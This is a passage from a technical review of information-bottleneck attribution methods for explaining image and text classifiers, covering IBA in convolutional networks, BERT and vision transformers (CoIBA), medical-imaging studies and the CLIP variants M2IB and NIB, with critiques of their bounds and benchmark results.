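| Final α | Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits, starting from ratio 0 | Bits, starting from α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.005 | −0.495 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.61 | 3.11 |

For independent Gaussian pixels, every value is half a bit too low, so their order doesn't change, but pixels with more noise than signal get negative scores. For other pixels the missing amount varies, so the order can change. The 64 wall pixels, for instance, would lose about 0.05 bits each if their noise were removed at the same rate.

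The more serious consequence is for scores of zero, the only scores for which IBA gives a guarantee. On this scale, a pixel that scores zero is half signal, and a classifier could well be using it. Chen and colleagues leave their proofs to an appendix and don't comment on the lower limit in the main text, so the limit may just be a slip in notation, and their code may start from a very negative $\alpha$. Anyone who wants to use the scores as bits would need to check which lower limit the code uses.

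### What an exact figure would count

Even if all of these steps worked as the theorem requires, the map would show information about the photograph, $I[X;Z]$, not information about the label. Premkumar (2025) finds that in pixel-space diffusion models, a large fraction of the total information goes into small-scale perceptual detail, whereas the link between images and class labels depends on semantic content and hardly at all on that detail. A pixel in a monkey's fur could therefore have many bits because fur is hard to predict, but contribute little to the answer "monkey".

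Denoising error can also measure information about a label or caption. Kong, Liu and colleagues run a pretrained denoiser twice, with and without the text, and integrate the squared difference between its two predictions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha) - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|y)\big\|^2\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the noisy image and $y$ is the text. If the caption makes no difference to the denoising, it provides no information about the image. In one example from Kong and colleagues, the word "airplane" gets almost no bits on the airplane itself, because the caption also contains "turboprop". This measure is much closer to what a reader probably expects from "3 bits about the monkey". But it needs two denoisers, and Kong and colleagues warn that the denoisers' errors enter with opposite signs, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.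 They also note that the value for a single image isn't unique, since different formulas can have the same average. And the result describes what the diffusion model has learned about images and captions, so it wouldn't explain why VGG-16 gave a particular answer.

### Restoring 3% of the pixel values

Chen and colleagues' main evidence is the test in which they restored colour values to an image of pure noise until the classifier was 90% confident. They call it the Minimum Necessary Information Metric and ran it on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. The table shows their VGG-16 results on this test, where lower scores are better, and on two of their other tests, where higher scores are better. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input back through the network, and HSIC-Attribution scores large square regions.

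| Method | Values restored | Insertion minus Deletion | Restored values inside the object's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2.5% | 0.854 | 51.1% |
| InputIBA | 13.2% | 0.841 | 46.8% |
| IBA | 16.5% | 0.774 | 48.8% |
| HSIC-Attribution | 82.1% | 0.145 | 37.7% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 99.2% | 0.152 | 7.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.5% | 0.156 | 7.9% |
| DeepLIFT | 99.5% | 0.163 | 8.0% |

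The new method needed about 3,800 colour values per photograph, compared with about 19,900 for InputIBA. However, the test closely matches the training of the first network, which learns to keep the classifier confident while noise replaces as much of the image as possible. The gradient methods, which had no such training, needed nearly the whole photograph. In the Insertion and Deletion comparison, the new method's lead over InputIBA was only 0.013.

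A small set of values that restores confidence isn't necessarily the evidence the classifier used on the intact photograph. The first network is given the label and has no smoothness requirement, so it could find a scattered pattern of the kind InputIBA's deep layer was meant to prevent. In the test against object outlines, Integrated Gradients restored nearly the whole picture, and 7.9% of what it restored lay on the object, which suggests that the objects covered about 8% of the picture. The new method scored 51.1%, which is somewhat reassuring. All three bottleneck methods scored above 99% on the ImageNet bounding boxes, but that test was less useful because the boxes were so large that Integrated Gradients scored 69%.

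The maps also changed, as they should, whenever Chen and colleagues randomised layers of VGG-16. But the method's own two networks start from random weights too, so part of the change could be variation between runs. Comparing two maps from the same unchanged classifier would show how large that variation is.

### Dependence without bits

HSIC-Attribution, which Novello, Fel and Vigouroux introduced in 2022, avoids estimating mutual information by using another measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It hides random combinations of regions, records the classifier's output each time, and scores each region by the HSIC between its visibility and the output. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

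HSIC measures whether pairs of runs that are similar in one variable tend to be similar in the other, using a function called a kernel to define similarity. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two variables are independent. In the simplest case, where the kernel is an ordinary product, it equals the squared covariance. Suppose a region is visible half the time, and the probability of "monkey" is 0.9 when it is visible and 0.5 when it isn't. The covariance is 0.1 and the HSIC is 0.01. If the outputs are percentages instead, the HSIC becomes 100. An HSIC value can't be interpreted without knowing the kernel and the scale, so it can be used to rank regions but not to measure how many bits they provide.

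In this example, though, a measurement in bits would be less informative than the HSIC. If nothing else varies, the output determines whether the region was visible, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if the probability rose only from 0.5 to 0.501, whereas the HSIC would fall from 0.01 to less than a ten-millionth.

In their comparison, Chen and colleagues ran HSIC-Attribution on a 7 × 7 grid, so each region of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the image. With regions of that size, a method could match the new method's 2.5% only if a single region were almost enough for the classifier. Part of the gap between 2.5% and 82.1% therefore comes from the grid.

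## Transformers: which layer to measure

IBA can assign a location's bits to a part of the photograph because the layers of VGG-16 roughly preserve positions. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers, don't have to preserve them. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word pieces in a text and square patches in an image, and keeps a vector for each token. In each layer, attention adds a weighted mix of information from the other tokens to each vector, and a small network then processes every vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "good" may also contain information about the "not" that came before it, so a score for that vector isn't necessarily a score for the word.

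### How much the tokens mix

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how much BERT, a language model with 12 layers, mixes information between words, based on how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input word. A vector's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of this response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The sentences had 58 tokens on average, so equal shares would have been 1.7%. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors depended more on some other word than on their own. Yet a linear function could identify the original word from 93% of the last layer's vectors. IBA's score for a deep vector combines the information about its own word with the information mixed in from other words.

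In vision transformers (ViTs), the amount of mixing between patches depends on the architecture. Many ViTs have a class token, an extra token from which the network computes its prediction. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that patch tokens in these models stay tied to their positions even in higher layers, but less so in models that average all patches instead. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), the last layer then mixes information from all patches. In one experiment, the final vector of a single patch was enough to classify an average of 75.75% of the validation images correctly.

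*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large models use some patch tokens to store information about the whole image and discard the local content. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that these tokens tend to lie in uniform background. If the classifier depends on such a token, IBA could correctly assign many bits to a patch of empty sky.

### The bottleneck in BERT

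Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) were the first to use IBA on a transformer, in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They fine-tuned BERT for several classification tasks, added noise to the output of one layer, usually the ninth, and fitted the mask with nearly the same settings as Schulz and colleagues. A token's score is the sum of the information in all its features.

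To test the scores, they removed the top 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. Besides the IMDB film reviews, they used AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and MNLI and RTE, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Larger drops are better:

| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated Gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
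| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI (same genres as in training) | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI (other genres) | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

IBA was clearly ahead on the film reviews and on MNLI, but behind both baselines on AG News, even though the paper claims better results on four datasets. RTE has only 277 examples, so a lead of 0.016 there means little. The baselines were probably also weaker than they could have been, because memory limits restricted LIME to 100 samples and Integrated Gradients to 10 steps.

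Jiang and colleagues then compared layers on 1,000 reviews from the IMDB test set. Bottlenecks after layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best scores. If they chose layer 9 because of this comparison, the IMDB result partly reflects a choice made on the test data.

They conclude that layers 8 and 9 encode the most important information for the prediction. However, BERT computes layer 9 from layer 1, so by the data-processing inequality layer 9 can't contain more information about the label than layer 1 does. It may hold that information in a form that later layers can use more easily. The test also removes words, so it favours layers in which the useful information is stored at the positions of the words that supplied it.

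### Maps from different layers disagree

In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues ran IBA at different layers of the same ViT and found that maps from layers further apart were less similar. For a photograph of a cannon, the map from layer 2 highlighted the barrel, the map from layer 5 the top of the wheels, and the map from layer 8 the bottom of the wheels. For a photograph of a racket, the early map highlighted the person holding it, and the deeper maps concentrated increasingly on the racket.

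They also recorded which layer gave the best Insertion or Deletion score for each image. Every layer was best for some images, but none was best for as many as a quarter of them. This alone doesn't show that the choice of layer matters much, because the best layer would also vary between images if all the layers scored nearly the same. But together with the low similarity between maps, it makes a single default layer hard to defend.

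The maps can disagree and all be correct, because each one shows which tokens the prediction depends on at that layer. By layer 8, the information about the barrel may have moved into the tokens over the wheels. A reader who wants to know which parts of the photograph mattered therefore has no reason to prefer one map over another.

Methods without a bottleneck have the same problem. *SkipPLUS* (2024) combines a ViT's attribution scores across layers and handles noisy layers separately, while *FocusViT* uses validation tests of faithfulness to combine the scores. For IBA, Hong and colleagues first tried the simplest version, running it at every layer and combining the maps. This improved the scores only for images the classifier was confident about, and it required a separate optimisation for each layer.

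### One mask for several layers

CoIBA fits a single mask and applies it to several layers. ViT-B, a standard 12-layer model, splits a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each with 768 features. At one layer, IBA would fit a mask value for every feature of every patch, or 150,528 values. CoIBA fits 196, one per patch, and uses each value for all of the patch's features in every masked layer. It can therefore weaken a whole patch, but it can't keep the patch's texture and drop its colour.

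The procedure starts with the mask almost fully open. At the first masked layer, CoIBA mixes the activations with noise, as in IBA. The classifier computes the next layer from the result, and CoIBA adds noise again with the same mask:

$$Z_l = \lambda R'_l + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon_l$$

Here $R'_l$ is what layer $l$ receives after all the earlier noise. The noise $\epsilon_l$ has the same mean and variance as the layer's activations in the unmodified network. For ViT-B, the masked range is given as layer 4 to layer 12, which appears to mean the eight layers from 4 to 11, counting from zero. The optimisation minimises the cross-entropy of the chosen class plus a penalty on the information that gets through. As in IBA, it takes ten steps with ten noisy copies each.

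CoIBA penalises only the information at the first masked layer, so there is just one trade-off weight, $\beta$, to choose. Penalising each layer separately would require a long search for a good balance of weights. After the optimisation, CoIBA combines the information from all masked layers into a map.

Because noise is added repeatedly, a mask value does not mean the same thing as in IBA. Suppose eight layers copy a Gaussian value and the mask is 0.9 at each one. The first bottleneck lets through 3.2 bits, but only 1.2 bits about the original value remain after the eighth. Hong and colleagues report that sharing the mask across more layers counteracts excessive compression at the first one, and they attribute this to relevant information from deeper layers. The accumulating noise could have the same effect, because the mask values must be higher to preserve the same amount of signal.

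### Does the first penalty limit the others?

Hong and colleagues justify the single penalty with a bound. If $Z_0$ is the clean input to the first bottleneck, $R_1$, and there are $L$ masked layers, they claim that

$$I[R_1;Z_1] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} I[Z_{l-1};Z_l]$$

They argue that no new information enters after the first bottleneck, and that each addition of noise reduces the information between one layer and the next. The data-processing inequality instead implies $I[R_1;Z_l] \le I[R_1;Z_1]$, which means later layers can't contain more information about the *original* activations than the first bottleneck let through. It doesn't limit $I[Z_1;Z_2]$ in the same way, because $Z_2$ can also carry information about the first layer's noise, which is part of $Z_1$.

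A small example violates the claimed bound. Two neighbouring patches of wall have Gaussian brightness values with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. With a half-open mask, the first bottleneck passes 0.80 bits about them. The next layer computes their difference, as an edge detector would. In clean photographs this difference has a variance of only 0.02, so the second bottleneck adds very little noise. But the first bottleneck added independent noise to each patch, which raises the variance of the difference to 0.505. The second bottleneck then passes 2.36 bits. The average of the two figures is 1.58 bits, about twice the supposed limit of 0.80. Only 0.007 of the 2.36 bits are about the original patches, and the rest describe the noise from the first bottleneck.

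The supplement proves that the usual Gaussian approximation overestimates the information at each layer, and that lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the information about the label. Both results are sound, but neither compares one layer with another, so they don't prove the bound between layers.

One extra assumption is enough to make the single penalty work. For one activation, the average penalty at layer $l$ is

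$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 v_l\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{nats}$$

where $v_l$ is the average squared distance of $R'_l$ from the clean layer's mean, divided by the clean variance. At the first masked layer $v_l = 1$. If the earlier noise never pushes the average $v_l$ of a patch's features above 1, no later penalty exceeds the first. Each penalty overestimates its own layer's information, so the penalty at the first layer is then at least the true average over all layers. For layers that merely copy a value, the assumption holds, because mixing signal with independent noise reduces the variance. In the wall example $v_2$ is about 25. Hong and colleagues don't report it for a real ViT.

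The position of CoIBA's noise may mean that even the data-processing inequality doesn't apply. According to the supplement, CoIBA adds the noise at the normalisation step before self-attention. In a standard ViT, a residual connection carries each patch's vector around this step unchanged, which is the kind of bypass that Schulz and colleagues avoided in ResNet-50. If the noise affects only the copy that goes into attention, part of the signal never goes through the first bottleneck, so the inequality fails. Each masked layer would then also receive a new noisy copy of the patch's vector. With a half-open mask, eight copies of one Gaussian value with independent noise provide 1.58 bits, while the first alone provides only 0.5.

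If a patch's mask value were exactly zero, the patch couldn't influence any other token from layer 4 onwards, because patches exchange information only through attention. But it may already have influenced them in earlier layers, and as in IBA, the mask never reaches exactly zero.

### How CoIBA compares with IBA

The table shows the results for ViT-B on ImageNet and the results on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made of known parts. The last column gives the best result among five other methods for vision transformers. ROAD and the Insertion and Deletion tests work as described for the ImageNet comparisons. The heat ratio is the InputIBA group's measure of overlap with the object.

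| Test | IBA | CoIBA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 17.23 | 13.01 | 15.84 |
| Insertion | 59.06 | 62.58 | 60.37 |
| ROAD, most relevant first (lower is better) | 20.99 | 16.63 | 17.93 |
| ROAD, least relevant first | 68.80 | 73.68 | 68.44 |
| Heat ratio | 0.297 | 0.248 | 0.277 |
| FunnyBirds, overall | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

CoIBA had the best Insertion and Deletion scores on all ten models in the main comparison, and it took about as long as IBA to produce a map, at 0.06 seconds for ViT-B. The comparison somewhat favours CoIBA, because Hong and colleagues searched for its best range of layers but fixed IBA at layer 6. On ViT-B, IBA had the best heat ratio of the seven methods and CoIBA ranked fifth, but CoIBA had the best heat ratio on most of the other models they tested.

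In FunnyBirds, the experimenter knows which parts distinguish one species from another and can remove them individually. The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. Completeness measures whether the map includes all the parts that matter, correctness whether its scores match the effect of removing each part, and contrastivity whether the map changes appropriately when the user asks about a different class.

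Three methods that propagate relevance or use gradients scored 0.87 to 0.88, well above plain IBA. IBA was the best of all at completeness (finding the parts that are enough for a prediction), with an average of 95.0%, compared with 92.6% for CoIBA. It was much worse than CoIBA at contrastivity (separating the evidence for two classes), scoring 71.7% compared with 98.2%. The gap in contrastivity accounts for nearly all of the difference between their overall scores.

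CoIBA still requires a choice of layers, since the user has to set a first and a last one. The next table gives Deletion and Insertion scores for several ranges in ViT-B, separately for images where the classifier had little confidence and for those where it had a lot:

| Masked range | Confidence below 20%: Deletion / Insertion | Confidence above 80%: Deletion / Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 4.17 / 13.04 | 27.88 / 62.34 |
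| 4–8 | 2.85 / 11.94 | 19.18 / 74.24 |
| 4–10 | 2.81 / 17.34 | 16.86 / 75.66 |
| 4–12 | 1.27 / 24.40 | 16.83 / 75.64 |
| 2–12 | 1.20 / 23.86 | 17.30 / 75.66 |
| 8–12 | 1.53 / 15.44 | 22.37 / 72.65 |

Starting the noise at layer 2 instead of 4 makes little difference, but stopping it early worsens the scores a lot. The residual connection could explain this. If the noise ends at layer 6, later attention layers can access the masked patches again without noise. Some of the gain also comes from using one mask value for all of a patch's features, since the same change improved plain IBA on low-confidence images.

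The choice of $\beta$ also has a large effect. The main text gives $\beta = 1$, but the supplement's table of settings gives 10. With $\beta = 10$, ViT-B recognised only 15.2% of the images it had originally classified correctly, so the published results almost certainly used 1. With $\beta = 1$, it recognised 98.8% of those images and 88.8% of the images it had originally got wrong. As with IBA, a mask fitted to the true label can produce a correct answer that the unmodified classifier did not give.

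### Bottlenecks trained into attention

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, objects that IBA and CoIBA test a trained model under disturbances that were absent from its training, so their results may not describe how it normally works. This objection applies particularly to CoIBA because it disturbs several layers at once. Murphy trains a small ViT with a bottleneck after each of its 36 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention layers. The training loss penalises the information in each head's output, measured as a KL divergence from a standard Gaussian.

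On 100 ImageNet classes, the model was 69.2% accurate without attention and 78.2% with ordinary attention. About one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and one nat per patch raised it by about two more. For 196 patches, these amounts are roughly 28 and 280 bits per photograph, compared with about 57,000 bits in IBA's results for ResNet-50.

Murphy's maps show how much information each patch receives from the rest of the image, while IBA's show how much signal a location passes on. In Murphy's model, a patch with zero bits can still contribute to the prediction, because the classifier averages over all patches. The model without attention classified every photograph from such patches.

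With a strong penalty, only one head stayed active, so Murphy could investigate what information it carried. The head seemed to mark patches that belonged to a repeated pattern. To check this, Murphy pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of a patch into an image, and the head's output moved further with each increase. Two other training runs produced a similar head. IBA measures how many bits pass but doesn't describe what they encode. However, Murphy's method requires training a new model for each information budget, so it can't explain the predictions of an existing model. *CIGMA* works with existing ViTs and uses an information measure to rank their attention heads, to find those that respond to the background.

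### Language models that generate text

BERT assigns one label to a whole text, whereas a generative language model produces a response token by token, so an explanation has to cover either one output token or the whole response. Two methods from 2026 score the tokens of a prompt without restricting the information in a layer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) removes what a token adds to the probability of the response, using only the model's next-token probabilities. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL divergence to measure the information lost when a token is masked, and combines it with two other measures of influence. A KL divergence between predictions with and without a token is also in bits or nats, but it measures how much the output changes, not how much of the token's information the model needs.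 HETA's combined score is no longer in bits or nats.

Learned masks are still used in language models, mostly to find which internal components matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several mask-learning methods with gradient methods on attention heads and the networks that process each token. The scores measure how well the selected components preserve the model's performance, and higher is better. On subject-verb agreement, two older mask-learning methods scored 1.10 and 1.22, below Integrated Gradients at 1.25, while the paper's new method scored 1.51. On school science questions, the older methods scored 1.71 and 1.33, above Integrated Gradients at 1.12, and the new method scored 3.29. Learned masks therefore didn't always rank components better than gradients did, and their advantage depended heavily on the task and on how the mask was trained.

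## Medical scans and image–caption pairs: maps compared with marked regions

ImageNet's boxes mark whole objects, but medical experts usually draw boxes around the evidence for a diagnosis, so their boxes are closer to what a good classifier should use. Several groups have compared information-bottleneck maps with such expert judgements, first for ordinary classifiers and later for models that match images with text.

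### Chest X-rays

In *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021), Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on two collections of chest X-rays. NIH ChestX-ray8 has labels for eight diseases, and experts drew boxes around the affected areas. BrixIA divides each lung into three regions and gives each region a severity score from 0 to 3. For the BrixIA test, a segmentation network outlined the lungs, so the accuracy of the outlines depends on that network.

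If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, ordinary IBA may mark only one, as with the two monkeys' faces, but a doctor would want to see both. Khakzar and colleagues therefore propose Inverse IBA, which looks for the smallest part of the image whose removal ruins the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I - \mathcal{L}_{CE}^{inv}, \qquad Z_{inv} = \lambda\,\epsilon + (1-\lambda)R$$

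The information penalty is the same as in IBA, but the classifier receives the opposite mixture, in which a high $\lambda$ means noise. The minus sign makes the optimisation raise the cross-entropy instead of lowering it. To stop the classifier from recognising pneumonia, noise has to cover both lungs, so both get high scores.

This changes what a score of zero means. In IBA, the classifier still makes its prediction when noise replaces every area that scores zero. In Inverse IBA, the classifier receives those areas intact and still fails, so a zero means that they aren't enough for the prediction, even together. The method can miss a predictive region when the classifier needs two at once, although Khakzar and colleagues write that it finds them all. If the classifier needs both edges of an enlarged heart, covering one edge is enough to ruin the prediction, so the other can score zero.

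Multi-layer IBA, their second variant, runs IBA after each of three blocks of the network, applies a threshold to each map and keeps only the pixels that pass all three thresholds. The table shows how well the thresholded maps overlap the marked regions, measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

| Method | NIH boxes | BrixIA, severity 0 or 1 | BrixIA, severity 2 | BrixIA, severity 3 |
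|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient | 0.114 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| IBA | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| Inverse IBA | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.243 |
| Multi-layer IBA | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.257 | 0.257 |

On the NIH boxes, IBA did no better than the plain gradient, and Inverse IBA did worse. Multi-layer IBA was clearly ahead, but its IoU was still only 0.189. If the map and the box had the same area, they would share about a third of it. Inverse IBA did much better on BrixIA, where the target is every region with a given severity.

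Khakzar and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the total severity of an X-ray, from 0 to 18, and adapted IBA by replacing the cross-entropy with a squared error. They compared the map with the severity of the region around each pixel. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.44 for two versions of the method, and 0.0004 for random maps. The model had never received separate scores for the regions, so the result suggests it had learned where the disease was worst. Some of the correlation may only show that the maps separate the lungs from the rest of the picture.

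The paper presents IBA's bits per pixel as an advantage because they make maps of different patients comparable. But all of its tests rely on thresholded maps, correlations or the order of the scores, so none of them uses the bit values themselves.

### Lung scans and blood cells

*Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Demir, Irmakci and colleagues, 2021) applied IBA to lung CT scans from 1,110 examinations in Moscow hospitals. The classifier, a ResNeSt network, learned only to tell Covid-19 from healthy lungs. The scans had no marked lesions, so four physicians compared IBA and Grad-CAM maps overlaid on 30 scans and chose the better map for each. They also graded how well IBA located the disease, from satisfactory to unacceptable. The physicians preferred IBA for most scans and found most of its maps successful. Demir and colleagues add that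 IBA tends to mark too little of the diseased area, as InfoMask did.

The physicians could judge whether a map fell on a lesion, but not whether the classifier had used that lesion. The classifier was also weak. It was right for 73.9% of the test scans, but answering "Covid-19" every time would have been right more often, since 77% of the scans in the collection show the disease. Its sensitivity of 74.7% and specificity of 71.1% show that it had learned something, but it missed a quarter of the infected patients, so a map that falls neatly on the lesions is a surprising explanation of its predictions.

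Demir and colleagues also removed everything outside the lungs from both sets of maps, so the physicians couldn't have seen whether the classifier responded to something at the edge of the scan. The maps are enlarged masks with values from 0 to 1, so this study didn't measure anything in bits either.

*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* compares Grad-CAM, LRP, IBA and InputIBA on a model that diagnoses types of leukaemia. The model receives images of many white blood cells from one patient and learns how much weight to give each cell. The comparison used data from 106 patients at one hospital and a second set of 242 blood smears with about 81,000 cells.

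A medical expert marked the relevant structures in a few cells from the second dataset, and the maps were compared with these marks by eye. In the first two published examples, all four methods agree with the expert. In the rest, they highlight different parts of the cell and match the expert only sometimes. No method did best overall in the removal tests, which use only the order of the scores. Grad-CAM did best on the first dataset, while LRP and InputIBA led the Insertion and Deletion tests on the second.

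IBA marked structures inside one cell that looked uniformly dark violet. The paper presents this as a detail that escapes the human eye. That may be true, but if a map gains support when it matches the expert's marks and is credited with a discovery when it doesn't, those marks can't be evidence against it.

### A bottleneck for images and captions

The methods above explain a class or a severity score. CLIP, a widely used model trained on 400 million image–text pairs, instead uses one encoder to turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another to do the same for a text. Training gives matching pairs a high cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

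Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, adapted IBA to such models. In their method, M2IB, the relevant information in an image is whatever it reveals about the embedding of its caption, and the reverse holds for the caption. Each input gets its own bottleneck and its own objective to maximise:

$$I[Z_{\text{image}};E_{\text{text}}] - \beta_{\text{image}}\,I[Z_{\text{image}};X_{\text{image}}]$$

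$$I[Z_{\text{text}};E_{\text{image}}] - \beta_{\text{text}}\,I[Z_{\text{text}};X_{\text{text}}]$$

Here $X$ is one input (the image or the text), $Z$ is its noisy representation at one layer, and $E$ is the final embedding of the other input. For an X-ray with a radiologist's sentence, the image map shows which parts of the image CLIP needs to match the sentence, and the text map shows which words it needs to match the image.

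The first term again requires a bound. Wang and colleagues assume that the other embedding, $e$, follows a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on $g$, the embedding produced from the noisy representation. The log-probability of $e$ is $-\tfrac12\|e-g\|^2$ plus a constant. Since both embeddings have length 1, $\|e-g\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(e,g)$, so the log-probability equals the cosine similarity plus a constant. M2IB therefore raises the similarity between the image and caption embeddings while penalising the information that the noisy representation keeps.

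M2IB replaces the cross-entropy with a weaker term, because it uses only one caption, whereas cross-entropy compares the right class with all the others. Features that make a picture look like a chest X-ray can raise its similarity to any sentence about lungs, so they can score highly even if they don't help distinguish pneumonia from a healthy chest.

The information penalty also differs from IBA's. M2IB uses noise with mean 0 and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every feature, and compares the result with a standard Gaussian. If a feature has the value $r$, its cost is

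$$\tfrac12\Big[\lambda^2r^2 + \sigma^2(1-\lambda)^2 - 1 - \ln\big(\sigma^2(1-\lambda)^2\big)\Big]\ \text{nats}$$

This is still an upper bound on average, but it can be much looser than IBA's. Suppose a feature equals 5 for every image, so it carries no information. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, M2IB assigns it about 5 bits. IBA subtracts the feature's mean first and assigns it 0.46 bits.

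A region can also score above zero when it contributes no information. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a completely closed mask scores 1 bit per feature, although only noise gets through. Wang and colleagues tried this value and 0.01, but their best settings all had $\sigma^2 = 1$, where a closed mask scores zero. They label their maps "relative importance" and don't report bits.

### M2IB on marked X-rays

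Wang and colleagues compared saliency maps with marked regions using MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays in which boxes show the area that each sentence describes. The model was a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology data. They kept the pixels in each map above a 75% threshold and measured their overlap with all the boxes for the corresponding sentence.

The table also includes three tests that don't use marked boxes. ROAR+ replaces the top-scoring pixels, fine-tunes the model on the damaged images and measures how much its loss on the intact images rises. Confidence Drop multiplies the image by its map and measures how far the similarity to the caption falls. Confidence Increase is the share of images for which the similarity rises. Lower scores are better only for Confidence Drop. RISE and KernelSHAP make their maps by testing many random masks, and the transformer method propagates relevance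 through the attention layers.

| Method | Overlap with boxes (IoU, %) | ROAR+ (%) | Confidence Drop | Confidence Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.56 | 3.54 | 2.76 | 12.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.77 | 12.67 | 2.37 | 10.24 |
| RISE | 10.97 | 16.79 | 3.94 | 7.28 |
| Gradient | 21.60 | 25.46 | 0.81 | 35.08 |
| Transformer method | 21.65 | 24.42 | 1.87 | 21.44 |
| M2IB | 22.59 | 38.70 | 0.55 | 45.92 |

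M2IB had the best overlap, but it beat the plain gradient by only one percentage point. The low figures are partly due to the measure. If the threshold always keeps a quarter of the image, as it does in ROAR+, the IoU for a box covering 10% of the image cannot exceed 40%, and a random map would score about 8%. Wang and colleagues add that boxes include healthy tissue around the disease and the model may have learned only a coarse relationship between X-rays and reports.

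M2IB's lead in ROAR+ was much larger, but its layer, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ had been chosen by their ROAR+ score on a separate set of images. Across the 27 combinations tried for the X-rays, the score ranged from 25.2 to 37.2, and the worst was about level with the best baseline. Mask leakage could also raise a ROAR+ score. If the shape of the gaps reveals the caption, the model can learn to rely on that shape during fine-tuning and then do badly on images without gaps.

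M2IB's high Confidence Increase resembles IBA's accuracy of 98.4%. M2IB fits the mask to the caption, so the masked image can match that caption better than the whole image did. On MS-CXR text, RISE was clearly better than M2IB in both confidence tests. Wang and colleagues explain that a short sentence has few possible masks, so a random search covers them well.

### Removing the noise and the trade-off weight

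M2IB's maps can differ between runs because of the noise, and they depend on $\beta$. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, propose a method, NIB, that needs neither. It multiplies all the features of one layer by the same number $\lambda$ and lets the variance of the noise shrink to zero, which leaves $\lambda z$. There is no mask to fit. The method moves $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and adds up each feature's effect on the way:

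$$A_i = \sum_c\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(\lambda z)}{\partial(\lambda z_{ic})}\;z_{ic}\;d\lambda$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between image and caption, $i$ is a location, and $c$ runs over the features at that location. This is Integrated Gradients applied to a layer's features with a baseline of all zeros, so the scores add up to the similarity with the full features minus the similarity with all features set to zero.

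Zhu and colleagues write the theory in terms of mutual information but compute cosine similarity, so their map values are not in bits. Removing the noise also removes the bottleneck, because anyone who knows $\lambda$ can divide by it and recover $z$ exactly. For a Gaussian feature with variance 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the scaled feature carries about 10 bits at $\lambda = 1$ and about 9 at $\lambda = 0.5$. As the noise shrinks, both figures grow without limit, while their difference stays at about 1 bit.

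NIB's scores can be positive or negative, unlike IBA's bits. Given a picture of a dog and a cat with the text "dog", M2IB also highlights the cat's face, while NIB treats the cat's face as negative evidence and leaves it out. NIB gives the same map every time and processed between 2.4 and 3.1 times as many image–caption pairs per second as M2IB.

Two settings remain, the layer and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. On captions from Flickr8k, going from 5 steps to 20 worsened the Confidence Drop from 0.38 to 0.83, and the other two datasets showed the same trend. Since more steps should make the result more accurate, the good results on text may depend partly on a rough approximation.

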